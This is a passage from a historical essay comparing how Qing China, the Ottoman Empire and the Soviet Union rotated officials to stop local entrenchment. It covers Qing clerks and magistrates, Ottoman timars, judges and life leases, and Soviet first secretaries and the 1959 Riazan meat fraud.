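The same thing happened at higher ranks. In 1679 a new governor of Fujian did not know whether he or the governor-general was responsible for starting the triennial review of civil officials. He asked his financial commissioner, who did not know either and asked his own secretary. The secretary said that by tradition the governor handled civil officials and the governor-general military ones. Chu and Saywell tell this story to show how unclear the division of duties was, but it also shows that the secretary knew how the province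 worked better than his superiors did.

Private secretaries gave the magistrate some protection. He chose them, paid them himself and could take them to his next post, so they had less reason to side with the clerks. A good legal secretary could tell when a clerk had slanted a document. But secretaries also formed their own network, and distance rules did not affect it because it moved with the officials. Many secretaries came from Shaoxing, trained under one another and found jobs for their friends in the offices of prefects and governors. A magistrate might hire a man because he knew the secretary in the provincial capital who would read the magistrate's reports.

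The magistrate also depended on the local gentry, the degree-holders and retired officials who lived in the county. They could speak to him in the official language and as social equals. They organised famine relief, repaired dykes and settled quarrels he had no time for. Some had served in other provinces while natives of those provinces governed this one, and many had friends in Beijing who could damage a magistrate's career.

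Tristan Brown describes a group that most accounts leave out, the yin-yang officers. Each county was supposed to have one, an official diviner who chose lucky dates for ceremonies and building work, led the rites at eclipses and supervised the local fortune-tellers. Yin-yang officers, physicians and clergy together held between a quarter and a third of the official posts in and around a county or prefectural office. They knew the dialect and customs, and often stayed longer than the magistrate. The yin-yang officers drew no salary and lived on fees, including payments from the diviners they supervised. In 1903 an official in Sichuan reported that yin-yang officers there were charging diviners more than ten times the legal amount. The local gentry seem to have valued the post because its holder could speak for them inside the government.

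Most surviving descriptions of clerks and runners come from officials, who had reason to blame their subordinates for extortion and delay. Bradly Reed's *Talons and Teeth* (2000), based on the archive of Ba county in Sichuan, finds that clerks and runners there were less lawless than their reputation. They had their own rules about fees, recruitment and the division of work, and took disputes about these rules to the magistrate. But an organised, partly self-governing staff would have been even harder for a new magistrate to control than corrupt individuals acting separately.

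### Gu Yanwu and Feng Guifen

Gu Yanwu (1613–1682), a scholar who remained loyal to the fallen Ming, thought that emperors had created this problem by distrusting their officials. He argued that emperors had taken so much power from officials that clerks now governed in the officials' name. He quoted the Song writer Ye Shi, who had said that officials no longer had hereditary fiefs but clerks did. Gu himself wrote that clerks entrenched themselves in the county offices and passed their positions from father to son and from brother to brother.

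Gu's essays *On the Prefectural System* propose nearly the reverse of avoidance and rotation. The court would choose magistrates from within 1,000 li of the county, so that they would know its customs. A new magistrate would serve three years on trial, and if he passed three more reviews at three-year intervals, he would keep the county for life. When he grew old, he could nominate a son, a younger brother or somebody else to succeed him. Gu expected such a man to look after the county's fields and granaries because they would in effect be his own.

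Gu anticipated the obvious objections, favouritism and rebellion. He answered the first with the example of Qufu, the home of Confucius, where the magistrate came from Confucius's own descendants. He wrote that few of these magistrates had failed through greed or cruelty, and he put this down to their situation rather than to any special virtue in the family. He answered the second by arguing that a single county was too small to fight the empire, and that the prefect could call on troops from its neighbours. The second answer is stronger, because Qufu was a famous place under unusual scrutiny and so is weak evidence of how an ordinary landowning family would have behaved. The court was not persuaded, and in 1756 it opened the Qufu post to outsiders.

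Around 1861, when much of the country was in revolt, Feng Guifen (1809–1874), an official from Suzhou, argued for relaxing avoidance in one of the essays in his *Protests from the Jiaobin Studio*. He wrote that long journeys put officials in debt before they started work, and that they arrived knowing neither the customs nor the speech of the place. He also thought a man serving near home would behave better because he would have to face his neighbours afterwards. Elsewhere Feng repeated a saying about three evils that all sound like *li* in Chinese: clerks, regulations and the profit clerks made by using the regulations. He wanted to abolish the clerks and give their work to educated men who had failed the higher examinations, with a chance of promotion if they did it well.

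Both men came from the wealthy gentry of the lower Yangzi, the class that would have filled the offices they wanted to create. Their remedies might have moved power from clerks to landowners without giving peasants any more protection. Still, Feng's plan addressed the clerks' need to live on fees. Longer tenure alone would not have changed that, although a magistrate who stayed for ten years would have learned more about his clerks.

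### What the system prevented

In more than two and a half centuries of Qing rule, no county magistrate turned his post into a hereditary lordship. The dynasty had seen early on that powerful men left in place could rebel. Wu Sangui, a Ming general who had joined the Manchus, governed the south-west from 1659 with his own army and filled many of the region's offices with his own men. When the court moved to dissolve his command in 1673, he rebelled, and the war lasted until 1681. For well over a century afterwards, none of the court's own governors led a comparable revolt.

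The clerks who gained from short tenures were much less dangerous to the throne. They had no troops, their influence stopped at the county boundary, and many officials and gentry despised them. They could divert taxes and sell access to justice, which badly hurt taxpayers and litigants and cost the treasury money. But an emperor who feared rebellion more than embezzlement might reasonably have accepted this trade-off.

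It is hard to say how much of this security came from avoidance and rotation. Magistrates had no armies either, and Gu's point about the size of a county applies to all of them. Governors faced many other restraints. The financial commissioner of each province reported to the Ministry of Revenue as well as to the governor. Governors and governors-general had overlapping duties and could impeach each other, although Chu and Saywell note that they rarely did, because each could easily find something to report about the other. The court also dismissed officials readily. About a quarter of governor-general tenures ended in demotion or dismissal, and more than half did in Zhili, where the emperor could most easily see what was happening.

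### Armies raised at home

In 1852 Zeng Guofan, a vice-minister from Hunan, was travelling to Jiangxi to run an examination when he learned that his mother had died. He went home to mourn, as the law required. The Taiping rebels, who would soon take Nanjing and hold it for eleven years, had just fought their way through Hunan, and the court ordered Zeng to help organise local militia. The rule of avoidance would have kept him out of any regular post in his home province, but mourning had brought him back, and the court's order gave him a reason to recruit there.

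Zeng Guofan built the Hunan Army through personal ties. He chose officers from among his friends, pupils and neighbours, and they enlisted soldiers from their own districts. If a commander left, his unit usually broke up, because the men had joined him rather than the dynasty. Chu and Saywell put the army at 120,000 men. Governors could appoint the commanders of such armies by letter, apparently without prior approval from the emperor or the Ministry of War. They also controlled much of the money, because their appointees ran the bureaus that collected *likin*, a new tax on goods in transit.

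Li Hongzhang, Zeng's former pupil, raised a similar army in his native Anhui in 1862. He became governor-general of Zhili in 1870 and stayed for twenty-five years, when the average tenure there was about three and a half. When his mother died in 1882, the court wanted him back after a hundred days of mourning instead of twenty-seven months. Governing Zhili didn't break the rule of avoidance, because Li came from Anhui, but he had brought his power base of Anhui officers and troops with him.

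Many historians have seen the beginning of China's later warlords here. Luo Ergang argued that soldiers had come to belong to their generals, and Franz Michael and Stanley Spector developed the idea that regional leaders with their own armies and revenues had escaped the court's control. Liu Kwang-ching replied that this power had clear limits, and Chu and Saywell largely agree with him. Beijing still chose the governors-general and could remove them. Many officers in the new armies wanted regular army ranks for the income and prestige, but those ranks put them under the court's authority and required them to attend an audience in the capital. In 1868 and 1869 the court cut the number of civil posts open to men who qualified through military service. In 1876 and 1877 it limited governors' acting appointments to a tenth of the posts in counties and similar districts.

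The careers of the two leading men also support this reply. In 1857, after the court had refused to give Zeng a governor's powers, he went home to mourn his father, and the court left him there for more than a year. He came back when it called him, and after his army captured Nanjing in 1864 he disbanded most of it. Li lost Zhili in 1895, after Japan defeated his forces, and did not resist. The court had also become more cautious about promotions. Han governors had become increasingly likely to rise to governor-general in the same area for most of the period after the early eighteenth century, but that likelihood fell sharply in the 1860s and early 1870s, when commanders like Zeng were strongest.

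Dismissal is a limited test, however, because a court that could remove a man might still be unable to manage without him or his army. In 1900 the court declared war on the foreign powers. Li, by then governor-general in Canton, and his colleagues in Nanjing and Wuchang refused to fight and made their own arrangements with the foreigners. The court punished none of them, and sent Li back to Zhili to help negotiate the peace. His successor there, Yuan Shikai, built up the best army in the country. The court moved Yuan to Beijing in 1907 and dismissed him in January 1909, and he retired quietly to Henan. When revolution broke out in October 1911, many of the army's senior officers still looked to him for leadership, and the court had to call him back to command it. He negotiated the dynasty's abdication four months later.

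## Ottoman rotation of governors, cavalrymen and judges

Chinese emperors moved officials who lived on salaries and fees. The Ottoman sultans, who ruled from about 1300 until 1922, also moved thousands of cavalrymen who lived on the taxes of particular villages. In much of medieval Europe, a warrior supported by land held it for life and left it to his son, so a king who wanted to move him had to take his property. The sultan could usually move a cavalryman without doing so, because the state owned most of the land. *In Different Times* (Barkey 1996), a study of how the Ottomans scheduled terms of office, puts the state's share at about 87 per cent when the empire was at its strongest.

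The cavalryman held a timar, the right to collect the taxes of one or more villages in return for military service. Peasant families farmed the land and could pass on that right. As Pamuk (2004) explains in *Institutional Change and the Longevity of the Ottoman Empire, 1500–1800*, the cavalryman lived in the countryside, took most of the taxes in produce, and used them to support himself and to train and equip a fixed number of soldiers. This gave the sultan a large army without having to bring the taxes to Istanbul and pay them out as wages. Governors lived on larger grants of the same kind. When the sultan dismissed a holder, the peasants kept farming and another man collected their taxes.

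Earlier sultans had taken much of this land from local lords and landowning families. In the Balkans they persuaded Christian lords to give up their feudal rights and become timar holders, without requiring them to convert to Islam. In Anatolia, the Asian part of modern Turkey, some families had owned land for centuries and had put it into religious foundations to protect it. Mehmed II (1451–81) turned private and foundation land into timars, and the families resisted so strongly that his successor had to slow down. Selim I (1512–20) resumed the policy. Where a local aristocracy was too well established to remove, the state settled for sharing the revenue of its estates.

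### Cavalrymen

A cavalryman who lost his timar still had to go to war, without income from land, and hope that his courage would earn him another grant. Even after the sultan issued an order in his favour, he had to find a suitable vacancy himself, and many men used gifts and bribes to shorten the search. Some became traders in the meantime. The wait lasted between three and seven years, after which a man who still had no land became a commoner again. Many holders nevertheless moved willingly because the next timar might be larger, as it often was while the empire was expanding.

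Barkey used the registers of timar grants to measure turnover in 1572, 1576 and 1582, and found that an average of 45 per cent of holders were moving in each year. At a constant rate, the average holding would last about 2.2 years. With three to seven years between holdings, there would have to be two to four men for every timar. These estimates are rough because the empire was at war in 1572 and 1582, and war opened vacancies through death and promotion. Barkey also warns that there are no reliable figures for the whole empire showing how many holdings rotated and how many passed from father to son.

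### Governors

A district governor commanded the cavalry of his district, and a governor-general supervised several districts. The historian Metin Kunt studied both ranks through the state's appointment registers. Seventy per cent of district governors around 1570 lost their posts within three years. Abu-el-Haj (1986) quotes this figure in *Metin Kunt, The Sultan's Servants*, a hostile review of Kunt's book. Terms were shorter by the 1630s, when few governors of either rank stayed for three years and close to 60 per cent of governors-general left office within one.

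Governors-general between posts usually received a new one fairly soon, and the state gave them other revenues while they waited. Süleyman I (1520–66) had also taken away their power to grant timars, so they could no longer reward their followers with land.

The Ottomans captured the fortress of Kanizsa, in what is now south-western Hungary, in 1600 and lost it in 1690. *Kanije Eyaleti İdarecileri* (Altı and Başkutlu, 2020) counts 57 governors in those ninety years, an average of about nineteen months each. The first lasted only a few days, because the grand vizier (the sultan's chief minister) decided that such an exposed place needed someone more experienced. He chose Tiryaki Hasan Pasha, who had governed nearby Szigetvár for about twenty years, and who held Kanizsa through a siege of more than two months in 1601. The court then moved him to other posts, but when the garrison petitioned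 in 1603 to have him back, the court agreed. Officials in the capital set rotation aside when they badly needed someone with local experience, as happened with the Qing magistrates whom governors promoted early.

Abu-el-Haj objects that Kunt's registers give the dates of appointments and dismissals but no reasons, so we cannot tell whether a change was a punishment, a promotion or the victory of a rival at court. He also suggests that terms became shorter because provincial posts mattered less. Kanizsa does not fit that suggestion well, because it was one of the most important fortresses on the Habsburg frontier and its governors still changed constantly.

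Hadım Süleyman Pasha stayed much longer, governing Egypt from 1525 to 1535. His successor, Hüsrev Pasha, later sent Istanbul a list of complaints about him so long that officials called it a register instead of a letter. *An Investigation of Official Corruption in Ottoman Egypt* reconstructs the case from orders issued in 1544 and 1545. Hüsrev accused Süleyman of taking over the state's sugar refineries, and of using a fictitious purchase to get nearly ten million litres of grain and selling it to Europeans. He also accused him of executing tribal leaders and a revenue supervisor when they held a great deal of money.

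The sultan's officials checked their files and found only summaries of Süleyman's accounts. They sent a team led by the chief judge of Aleppo, in Syria, and told each member to post a representative with every other member so that nobody could inspect anything alone. But Hüsrev, who had governed Egypt for only two years, was 140,106 gold pieces short, while Süleyman had sent his payments regularly. The next volume of orders is missing, so the outcome is unknown. Replacing Süleyman with Hüsrev had at least given Istanbul a critic who knew the province's accounts, although Hüsrev had good reason to blame his own shortfall on someone else.

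### Judges

Judges, or kadis, applied Islamic law and the sultan's decrees and settled disputes between peasants and officials. A judge did not report to the governor. İlhan (2024), in *Osmanlı/Türk Taşra Yönetim Sisteminin Örgütlenme İlkeleri Bakımından Tarihsel Dönemlendirilmesi*, describes each judge's district as directly subordinate to the capital, an arrangement meant to balance the judge against the military governor.

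Judges could threaten the sultan because part of their authority came from religion rather than from him. In some earlier Islamic cities, such as Nishapur in Iran, a few learned families had controlled the local judgeship for long periods. The Ottomans prevented this by sending the same man to places as far apart as Kayseri in central Anatolia and Baghdad. The usual term fell from three years to two, then to twenty months, and by the eighteenth century to eighteen months.

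A judge received no court fees between posts. He was supposed to spend the time improving his knowledge under a senior scholar, who reported on his progress, but living in Istanbul and attending its ceremonies was expensive. The highest-ranking judges received generous allowances, while ordinary ones rarely got anything. Many therefore took bribes and overcharged while in office to save for the months between posts. The seventeenth-century traveller Evliya Çelebi would note what a judgeship earned "in justice" and then put its earnings "in injustice" at double that sum.

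### Strangers to one another

Barkey argues that these different timetables made it hard for anyone in the provinces to organise against the sultan. A peasant who farmed the same land for thirty years would have known roughly eighteen judges, at twenty months each, and, if the turnover in Barkey's three sample years was typical, roughly fourteen cavalrymen. Because the schedules did not coincide, a governor and a judge who had begun to trust each other could expect one of them to leave soon.

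Barkey contrasts this with France, where peasants angry about taxes could often find a leader in the local nobleman. His family had lived among them for generations, and he might have his own quarrel with the king. An Ottoman cavalryman was less suited to this role, because he was often away at war and tried to get what he could from the village before he lost it. The judge was a more natural ally, but he also moved on, and the bribes he took made peasants distrust him. She thinks this distrust helped the sultan. Court records contain many complaints from peasants and cavalrymen, but the two groups rarely acted together.

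Officials didn't know how long their terms would last, which also gave the sultan some control over them. An official who behaved well might be allowed to stay longer, so he had a reason to please the government in the capital even if he disliked the system.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to rotation. The Ottoman countryside also differed from the French in having few hereditary nobles and little private land, and either difference could have made joint revolts less likely. Barkey herself cites state ownership of land as part of the explanation.

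The provinces were also not peaceful. Around 1600 many peasants left the land, acquired muskets and fought for the state as mercenaries. When a war ended, the state stopped paying them and many became bandits. One of their leaders, Canboladoğlu Ali Pasha, offered the sultan more than 16,000 soldiers in exchange for fourteen high offices in the east for himself and his men. Barkey treats this as another kind of scheduling, in which grand viziers gave such men governorships during a campaign and destroyed them afterwards. In 1658 several governors-general joined a revolt under Abaza Hasan Pasha, and according to Kunt the state needed all its resources to suppress it. These revolts are compatible with Barkey's narrower claim, because they were not alliances between peasants and their landholders. But they show that officials without strong ties to a province could still combine against the sultan,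 and frequent dismissal gave them a shared grievance.

### More candidates than posts

Barkey's own evidence suggests that rotation began largely because there were too many candidates, so the sultans may not have designed it to keep these groups apart. Each conquest brought more soldiers who expected land, and religious schools attracted peasants' sons who expected to become judges. The state could employ more of them if each served for a shorter time. Rotation also saved money, because officials between posts usually received no pay. In 1597 a decree made new candidates for judgeships wait three years and guaranteed judges in small towns two full years in office, but later governments shortened the terms again.

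Barkey accepts this history and describes the increase in central control as a by-product that rulers noticed and chose to keep. That is plausible, since a practice that started as a way of sharing out jobs could still have kept officials weak. But if sultans had been adjusting terms to the danger that officials posed, terms should have shortened when officials became more threatening. Judges' terms shortened as the queue for posts grew, so a term of eighteen months is better evidence of the number of unemployed graduates than of how long a judge needed to become dangerous.

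The queue also encouraged judges and cavalrymen to extract what they could quickly, because they might soon have no income for years. The simple tenure model leaves this out. Some Ottoman writers understood the problem, and one urged the sultan to give governors-general long appointments because insecure men were likely to act unjustly.

Rotation also failed to break ties that moved with the official. A governor travelled with a household of soldiers, secretaries and servants who depended on him, and a powerful household could place its members in other posts. *The rise of the Köprülü family*, a study of the family that held the grand vizierate from 1656, argues that within twenty years its first two grand viziers had built the most effective political network of the century, reaching from the provinces into the central bureaucracy. Barkey concedes that the richest officials could gather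 followers in spite of rotation. Rotation most weakened the lesser officials, who could not afford a large household.

### Frontier lords and local deputies

The Ottomans never applied the timar system everywhere, and left existing landholding largely unchanged in eastern Anatolia, Iraq, Egypt, Yemen, North Africa and what is now Romania. Pamuk explains that they wanted to avoid unrest, and probably lacked the staff and money to do otherwise. Some old families that had been strong enough to resist the conquest kept their lands by inheritance, as long as they sent men to the sultan's wars. So the sultan often did not rotate the families most capable of rebelling.

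In distant provinces even appointed governors could stay for a long time. Sanders (2019), in *Dependent Power*, collected the careers of the governors of Constantine, in what is now eastern Algeria. Eight men held the post between 1567 and 1672, or about thirteen years each, compared with nineteen months at Kanizsa. Judging by their names, the last three were a father and two sons. Sanders reports that only 4 to 6 per cent of district governors elsewhere served for more than three years. (This presumably refers to the decades after 1570, when Kunt's figures still leave about 30 per cent.)

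Ottoman rules, like Genoa's rules for its podestà, discouraged governors from marrying into local families, but such marriages became common in Constantine. A general named Kelian-Hussein arrived in 1713, after six years of governors who served so briefly that little more than their names survives. Tribes in the Aurès mountains were in revolt and defeated his first expedition. He then married into one of the leading tribes, and his later campaigns succeeded. Ahmed Bey, who governed from 1756 to 1771, made two such marriages. He had been known as "El Turki", the Turk, but by the time he took office people called him "El Colli", after the Algerian town where he had lived.

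Sanders concludes that a governor of Constantine needed local relatives to survive. The evidence is suggestive, but a governor who stayed longer also had more time to marry into a local family. If she is right, the sultan's representative could govern there only because he had the ties that rotation was meant to prevent.

In the core provinces, deputies gained from the governors' short stays. A governor who expected to leave within a year, and who might spend most of it at war, needed a deputy who already knew how to collect the revenue, so he often appointed a local man. Judges also rented out their posts to deputies. Like the clerks in a Chinese county office, these deputies could stay when the official left, but many were wealthy men who would have been powerful anyway. Kunt saw the governors' growing dependence on deputies as one source of the provincial notables, or ayan, who dominated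 much of the empire in the eighteenth century. Abu-el-Haj replies that no governor had ever managed without local elites. Both could be right, since short terms may have strengthened an existing dependence.

### Leases for life

The timar system declined when cavalry became less useful. From the late sixteenth century the sultans needed more infantry with muskets, who wanted wages in coin. The treasury therefore moved many villages from timars to tax farms. A tax farmer bought at auction the right to collect a particular tax, paid the state an agreed sum and kept whatever else he collected. Contracts originally ran for a year or so, but during the seventeenth century the treasury lengthened them, sometimes to five years or more, and asked for a larger share of the price in advance.

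Short contracts caused the same problem as short postings, because a tax farmer had little reason to care what happened to a village after his contract ended. The historian Ariel Salzman cites a report that villages were suffering under such contracts, and a record of an auction in 1694–95 at which no one bid for many villages, two customs stations and a Bosnian soap factory. In 1695 the government responded by offering leases for life, called *malikane*. Its officials hoped that a man who expected to keep a village would look after it, which is close to the argument Josephus attributed to Tiberius. Pamuk thinks the government's main purpose was to borrow money.

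Suppose a group of villages yields 1,000 silver coins a year, of which the treasury takes 400. The winning bidder pays 3,000 upfront for the lease and keeps 600 a year, so he recovers his payment after five years and profits for the rest of his life. The treasury has borrowed from him by taking five years of his earnings in advance, and this makes him hard to remove. If it wants him out in the second year, it must either return money it has probably spent or break its promise, which would frighten other bidders.

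The leaseholder also gained administrative autonomy and could pass shares in the lease to his sons. In theory the villages returned to the state when he died, but Pamuk says the treasury often could not get them back. He considers this the system's main financial weakness, because total revenue fell over time. Ursinus (2012) describes a better early effect. The central budget had been in deficit almost every year of the seventeenth century, and Ursinus gives the life leases some of the credit for balancing it later, as long as there was no major war.

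Judges kept rotating until well into the nineteenth century, after rotation had ended for some other officials. They had taken over some of the work of the vanished cavalrymen, and the treasury had no comparable reason to sell their posts for life.

### Did the notables weaken the state?

Notables collected taxes under these leases, lent money, raised troops and served as governors' deputies. Some later became governors. By the 1790s most senior provincial officials were notables, especially in the Balkans, according to *In the Name of the Sultan* (2012). Sultan Selim III tried to reverse this at Belgrade in 1793 by appointing Hacı Mustafa Pasha, a career bureaucrat without a local power base. In 1801 rebellious janissaries, members of the sultan's standing infantry, killed Mustafa Pasha and took over the province.

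Historians once treated the notables as a symptom of Ottoman decline, in which a strong central government lost its provinces to local bosses. This view relied partly on Ottoman writers who wanted to restore earlier institutions. Abu-el-Haj points out that many of these writers belonged to groups that were losing influence, and so had reason to describe their own losses as the decline of the empire.

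Pamuk and Salzman argue that the notables helped the empire to function. The civil service in Istanbul never had more than about 1,500 members, far too few to assess and collect taxes across three continents. Life leases gave this work to people already in the provinces. Pamuk estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people in the capital and another 5,000 to 10,000 in the provinces, together with many subcontractors and financiers, controlled most of the state's revenue in the eighteenth century. All of them would have lost their contracts if the state had collapsed. Pamuk believes this shared interest helps explain why the Ottomans survived a century in which the Safavid empire in Iran and the Mughal empire in India fell apart. İlhan likewise sees a distinct form of government in the years from 1695 to 1842, in which local elites competed and bargained over public duties and worked through local councils.

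The newer view explains the empire's survival better, but people who profit from a state may want to control it as well as preserve it. In 1808 Alemdar Mustafa, a notable from the Danube town of Ruse, marched on Istanbul with his own army, deposed the sultan and put another on the throne. His power rested on local roots, and rotation was supposed to prevent this kind of threat.

The new sultan, Mahmud II, spent much of his reign breaking the notables' power. With a stronger army, the government took back many of the life leases in the 1830s and phased out the rest in the 1840s. It also tried to collect rural taxes through its own officials, but it had too few capable administrators and had to return to tax farming.

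## Soviet reshuffles of regional party leaders

Unlike the Ottoman government, the Communist Party, which ruled the Soviet Union until 1991, had plenty of local administrators. At the end it employed 86,000 people in its local offices, according to Hlevnjuk's (2003) archival study of relations between Moscow and the regions, *Sistema centr-regiony v 1930-1950-e gody*.

The most powerful local officials were the first secretaries of the regional party committees. Each region also had a government, headed by the chairman of its executive committee, but the first secretary outranked him and answered to Moscow for the region's harvests, factories and appointments. The post could also lead to national leadership. According to *The Soviet Regional Leadership* (1978), two-thirds of the 1971 members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had spent at least five years in charge of a region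 or a republic. Nikita Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev both rose this way to lead the country. A Soviet leader who appointed a capable first secretary might therefore be training his own replacement.

Moscow chose the first secretary of each regional committee, although the committee's members formally elected him. It did so through the nomenklatura, a list of posts that nobody could fill without the approval of a particular party body. In 1926 the Politburo reserved 1,541 posts, including the leadership of the most important regions, for decisions by the party's highest bodies. Appointments on a second list needed the agreement of the party's personnel department. By March 1953 the central list covered more than 45,000 posts. Regional and district committees kept their own lists for less important jobs, so the same system let a first secretary choose many of the people under him.

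### Why officials formed family circles

A family circle was a group of local officials who protected one another from Moscow. Soviet leaders used the term as an accusation, but their own planning system gave officials strong reasons to form such groups. Oliver explains in *Turnover and "Family Circles" in Soviet Administration* (1973) that plans were tight, supplies were chronically short, and Moscow rewarded success generously and often punished failure severely. A good year could make matters worse, because planners then expected more the next time.

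In the mid-1930s a state farm director and the head of a tractor station told an inspector that they had orders to build but no materials. The supply office had told them that everything was already allocated, then offered them nails and glass from a freight car in return for meat, bread and money. They broke the law because they could not build otherwise. Getty (1997), in *Pragmatists and Puritans*, found this story in the records of the Party Control Commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. He also describes a state farm director who sold 450 pigs without permission. The district party committee, the district government and the prosecutor had all received pigs from the farm, so none of them complained.

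Everyone involved in a deal like this had a reason to give Moscow the same answer if it asked questions. The prosecutor could hardly charge the director without having to account for his own pigs, and the party committee needed the farm to meet its plan.

The circles also absorbed the people who were supposed to expose them. Until 1934, local party organisations elected the control commissions that inspected them, so a first secretary could in effect pick his own inspectors. Stalin then created the Party Control Commission, whose regional representatives came from Moscow and answered only to it. In Smolensk, this led to conflict between Leonid Paparde, an inspector who saw class enemies everywhere, and the first secretary, Ivan Rumiantsev, who wanted the flax harvested and hired useful people whatever their background. Getty argues that Moscow needed both kinds of men, because a secretary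 with enough authority to get results could also ignore orders. By 1937 the attempt to balance them had failed.

### The circles of the early 1930s and the terror

Rumiantsev had run the Smolensk region since 1929, and factories and a district were named after him. Few others had stayed so long. At the start of 1933, more than 70 per cent of the 109 secretaries of regional and republican committees had held their posts for less than two years.

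Historians disagree about how powerful the regional party leaders were. Getty calls them "practically autonomous satraps", because Moscow was far away and relied on them to force peasants into collective farms. Hlevnjuk thinks they were weak, since many spent these years fighting their own colleagues. In 1930, for example, several party leaders in Western Siberia asked Moscow to remove their first secretary. Stalin usually took the first secretary's side in such disputes. Both historians could be right, because a first secretary who dominated the villages of his region might still need Stalin's protection against his own deputies.

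In early 1937 Stalin complained to the Central Committee, to which the Politburo nominally answered, that party secretaries were choosing people for personal loyalty. Both of his examples were men who had moved between regions. Mirzoyan, the party leader in Kazakhstan, had brought 30 or 40 of his "own" people from his earlier posts in Azerbaijan and the Urals. Vainov had done the same when he moved from the Donbass to Yaroslavl. Stalin said that such a group gave its leader some independence from local organisations and even from the Central Committee. Another transfer would not have broken up the group, because it moved with its leader, as an Ottoman governor's household did.

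Stalin destroyed these groups by having almost a whole generation of regional leaders killed or imprisoned in 1937 and 1938. Of the 333 regional and republican secretaries in office at the start of 1939, 293 had reached that rank since early 1934, most of them in 1937 and 1938. More than 60 per cent were 35 or younger.

No ordinary reshuffle could have removed so many local ties at once, but the new secretaries faced the same plans and shortages. After the war Moscow made much the same complaints about them. In 1946 the Politburo found that ministries were giving regional leaders gold watches, hunting guns and money, and it banned these gifts, partly because they led to "family" relations between party officials and the managers they were supposed to supervise.

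### Post-war rotation, 1946–52

The regional leadership changed much less after the war than the number of reshuffles suggests. Fedorov (2018), in *Rotation of First Secretaries of Regional Committees of the All-Union Communist Party*, estimates that only about a third of the leadership was new by the end of 1952. Fedorov used party archives to count 111 changes of first secretary in the 64 to 67 regions of the Russian republic, which implies an average posting of about four years. But 60 of these changes involved the same people moving between regions, or out to Moscow and back.

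Vladimir Lukianov, for example, moved from Kirov to Ivanovo in 1947, and Moscow transferred him again in 1952. Nikiforov (2024), in *Politically mature and experienced one*, considers Lukianov's moves between regions typical of the successful men whom Stalin had promoted in the late 1930s. Lukianov could expect Moscow to keep moving him to new regions.

Central officials in Moscow thought that a regional first secretary who stayed for more than four or five years got used to shortcomings and lost his authority. In 1947 they listed eight men who had "sat too long" and needed to move, but they transferred only one that year, Lukianov, mainly because they had few replacements. They usually promoted second secretaries, the first secretaries' deputies. When they reviewed 66 of these deputies, they found only 24 fit to lead a region, and a final check cut the list to 15. Only four of those 15 ever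 became first secretaries.

The worry about authority had some basis. In Sverdlovsk, 6.5 per cent of delegates to the regional party conference voted against the first secretary, Nedosekin, in 1948, and 11 per cent did in 1950. Moscow sent him on a training course in 1951 while he kept his post, then moved him to Tula in 1952, probably to avoid an embarrassing vote at the next conference. His long stay seems to have earned him opponents as well as allies, a possibility missing from the simple model of entrenchment.

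Training accounted for nearly 40 per cent of all the changes. Moscow also replaced several leaders of a region at once on at least twenty occasions. Only four of these ended in arrests or worse, all connected with the Leningrad affair of 1949, in which Stalin accused the city's leaders of dealing with patrons in Moscow without the Central Committee's knowledge and had several of them shot.

Some leaders hardly moved, especially in the non-Russian republics. Bagirov ran Azerbaijan from 1933 to 1953. When state auditors found widespread abuses there in 1948, he collected damaging material about them and sent it to Stalin, who took his side and cut the auditors' powers. Grigorii Arutinov led Armenia from 1937 to 1953. *Structures of Trust after Stalin* (Gorlizki 2013) quotes his request to resign, in which he pointed out that district secretaries were not supposed to stay more than three to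 five years and that he had stayed sixteen. He asked to resign only after the arrest of Lavrentii Beria, the police chief whom Arutinov's accusers called his patron.

### Khrushchev and the Riazan fraud

After Stalin died in March 1953, Khrushchev used regional appointments to win the struggle to succeed him. Metelkina (2012) reports in *Features of Rotation of Political Elite in RSFSR* that by February 1956 the party had replaced 45 of 84 first secretaries, many of them with Khrushchev's supporters. When most of the Politburo (then called the Presidium) tried to remove him in 1957, he appealed to the Central Committee, whose many regional secretaries kept him in office.

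He had also given them more freedom. The party cut the central nomenklatura from 45,000 posts to about 12,600 by 1956, and for a quarter of those Moscow only checked appointments made by others. In 1959 the leadership had to warn regional committees against appointing and dismissing people in the remaining posts without permission. The same year, central officials complained that a "narrow circle" of supposedly irreplaceable men moved from one post to another and kept younger people out. Only 100 of the 730 regional and republican secretaries were under 40, whereas in 1940 more than half had been under 35.

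The danger of a settled local group became obvious in Riazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow. Its first secretary, Aleksei Larionov, promised in January 1959 to deliver 150,000 tonnes of meat that year, three times the plan. In December he announced that he had done it. Gorlizki (2013), in *Scandal in Riazan*, shows from archival records that the region had really produced about 60,000 tonnes. Officials made up the difference in three ways:

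1. They bought meat and cattle elsewhere, even from shops in Moscow, and delivered it as Riazan's own. This was expensive but legal.
2. They used a rule that let farms count thin cattle towards the plan and keep them for fattening. Some of these animals did not exist, and officials counted others twice.
3. They wrote false receipts. Shops and cooperatives sold meat back to the farms on paper, and the farms then delivered it to the state again.

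The false receipts were the most dangerous method, because farms, buyers, shops and accountants all had to sign them and any one of them could expose the fraud. Gorlizki found the largest amounts in five districts whose secretaries Larionov had known and promoted for years. Fifteen of the 18 district secretaries Larionov relied on most in 1956 were still in their posts in May 1960. When an official in one of these districts wrote to Khrushchev to ask where the meat was, the district secretary collected more than 60 signatures calling him a slanderer.

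Gorlizki compares Riazan with Kirov, a similar region whose first secretary, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was just as determined to win the national competition for meat. Pcheliakov constantly bullied and dismissed his subordinates, so few of them had worked together for long.

| Meat in 1959, in tonnes | Riazan | Kirov |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported | 150,000 | about 97,000 |
| Bought from elsewhere or from the population | 39,500 | about 37,000 |
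| Cattle counted but left on farms | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| False receipts | 16,800 | under 1,000 |

The two regions bought similar amounts but differed greatly in their use of methods that required officials to trust one another. Kirov had promised less in 1959 and so had less to fake, which could explain part of the gap. But in April 1960 Pcheliakov raised that year's promise to an impossible 180,000 tonnes, and investigators still found no more than 895 tonnes of false receipts for the first half of the year. The comparison covers only two regions, but it supports the idea that turnover among subordinates makes a risky fraud harder to organise. However, this turnover resulted from Pcheliakov's own bad temper, since Moscow had left both first secretaries in place for years.

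Larionov killed himself in September 1960 as Moscow prepared to dismiss him. Khrushchev then ordered investigations elsewhere, and the party replaced 26 first secretaries in the Russian republic in 1961, the most in any year of his rule.

In October 1961 a party congress adopted rules requiring every regular election to replace at least a quarter of the Central Committee, a third of each republican and regional committee, and half of each city and district committee. Members could normally serve no more than three terms in a row, although prominent leaders could stay longer if they won three-quarters of a secret vote. The rules limited how long people could sit on a committee but did not restrict where their successors came from, so a first secretary could comply by replacing a third of his regional committee with his own district secretaries.

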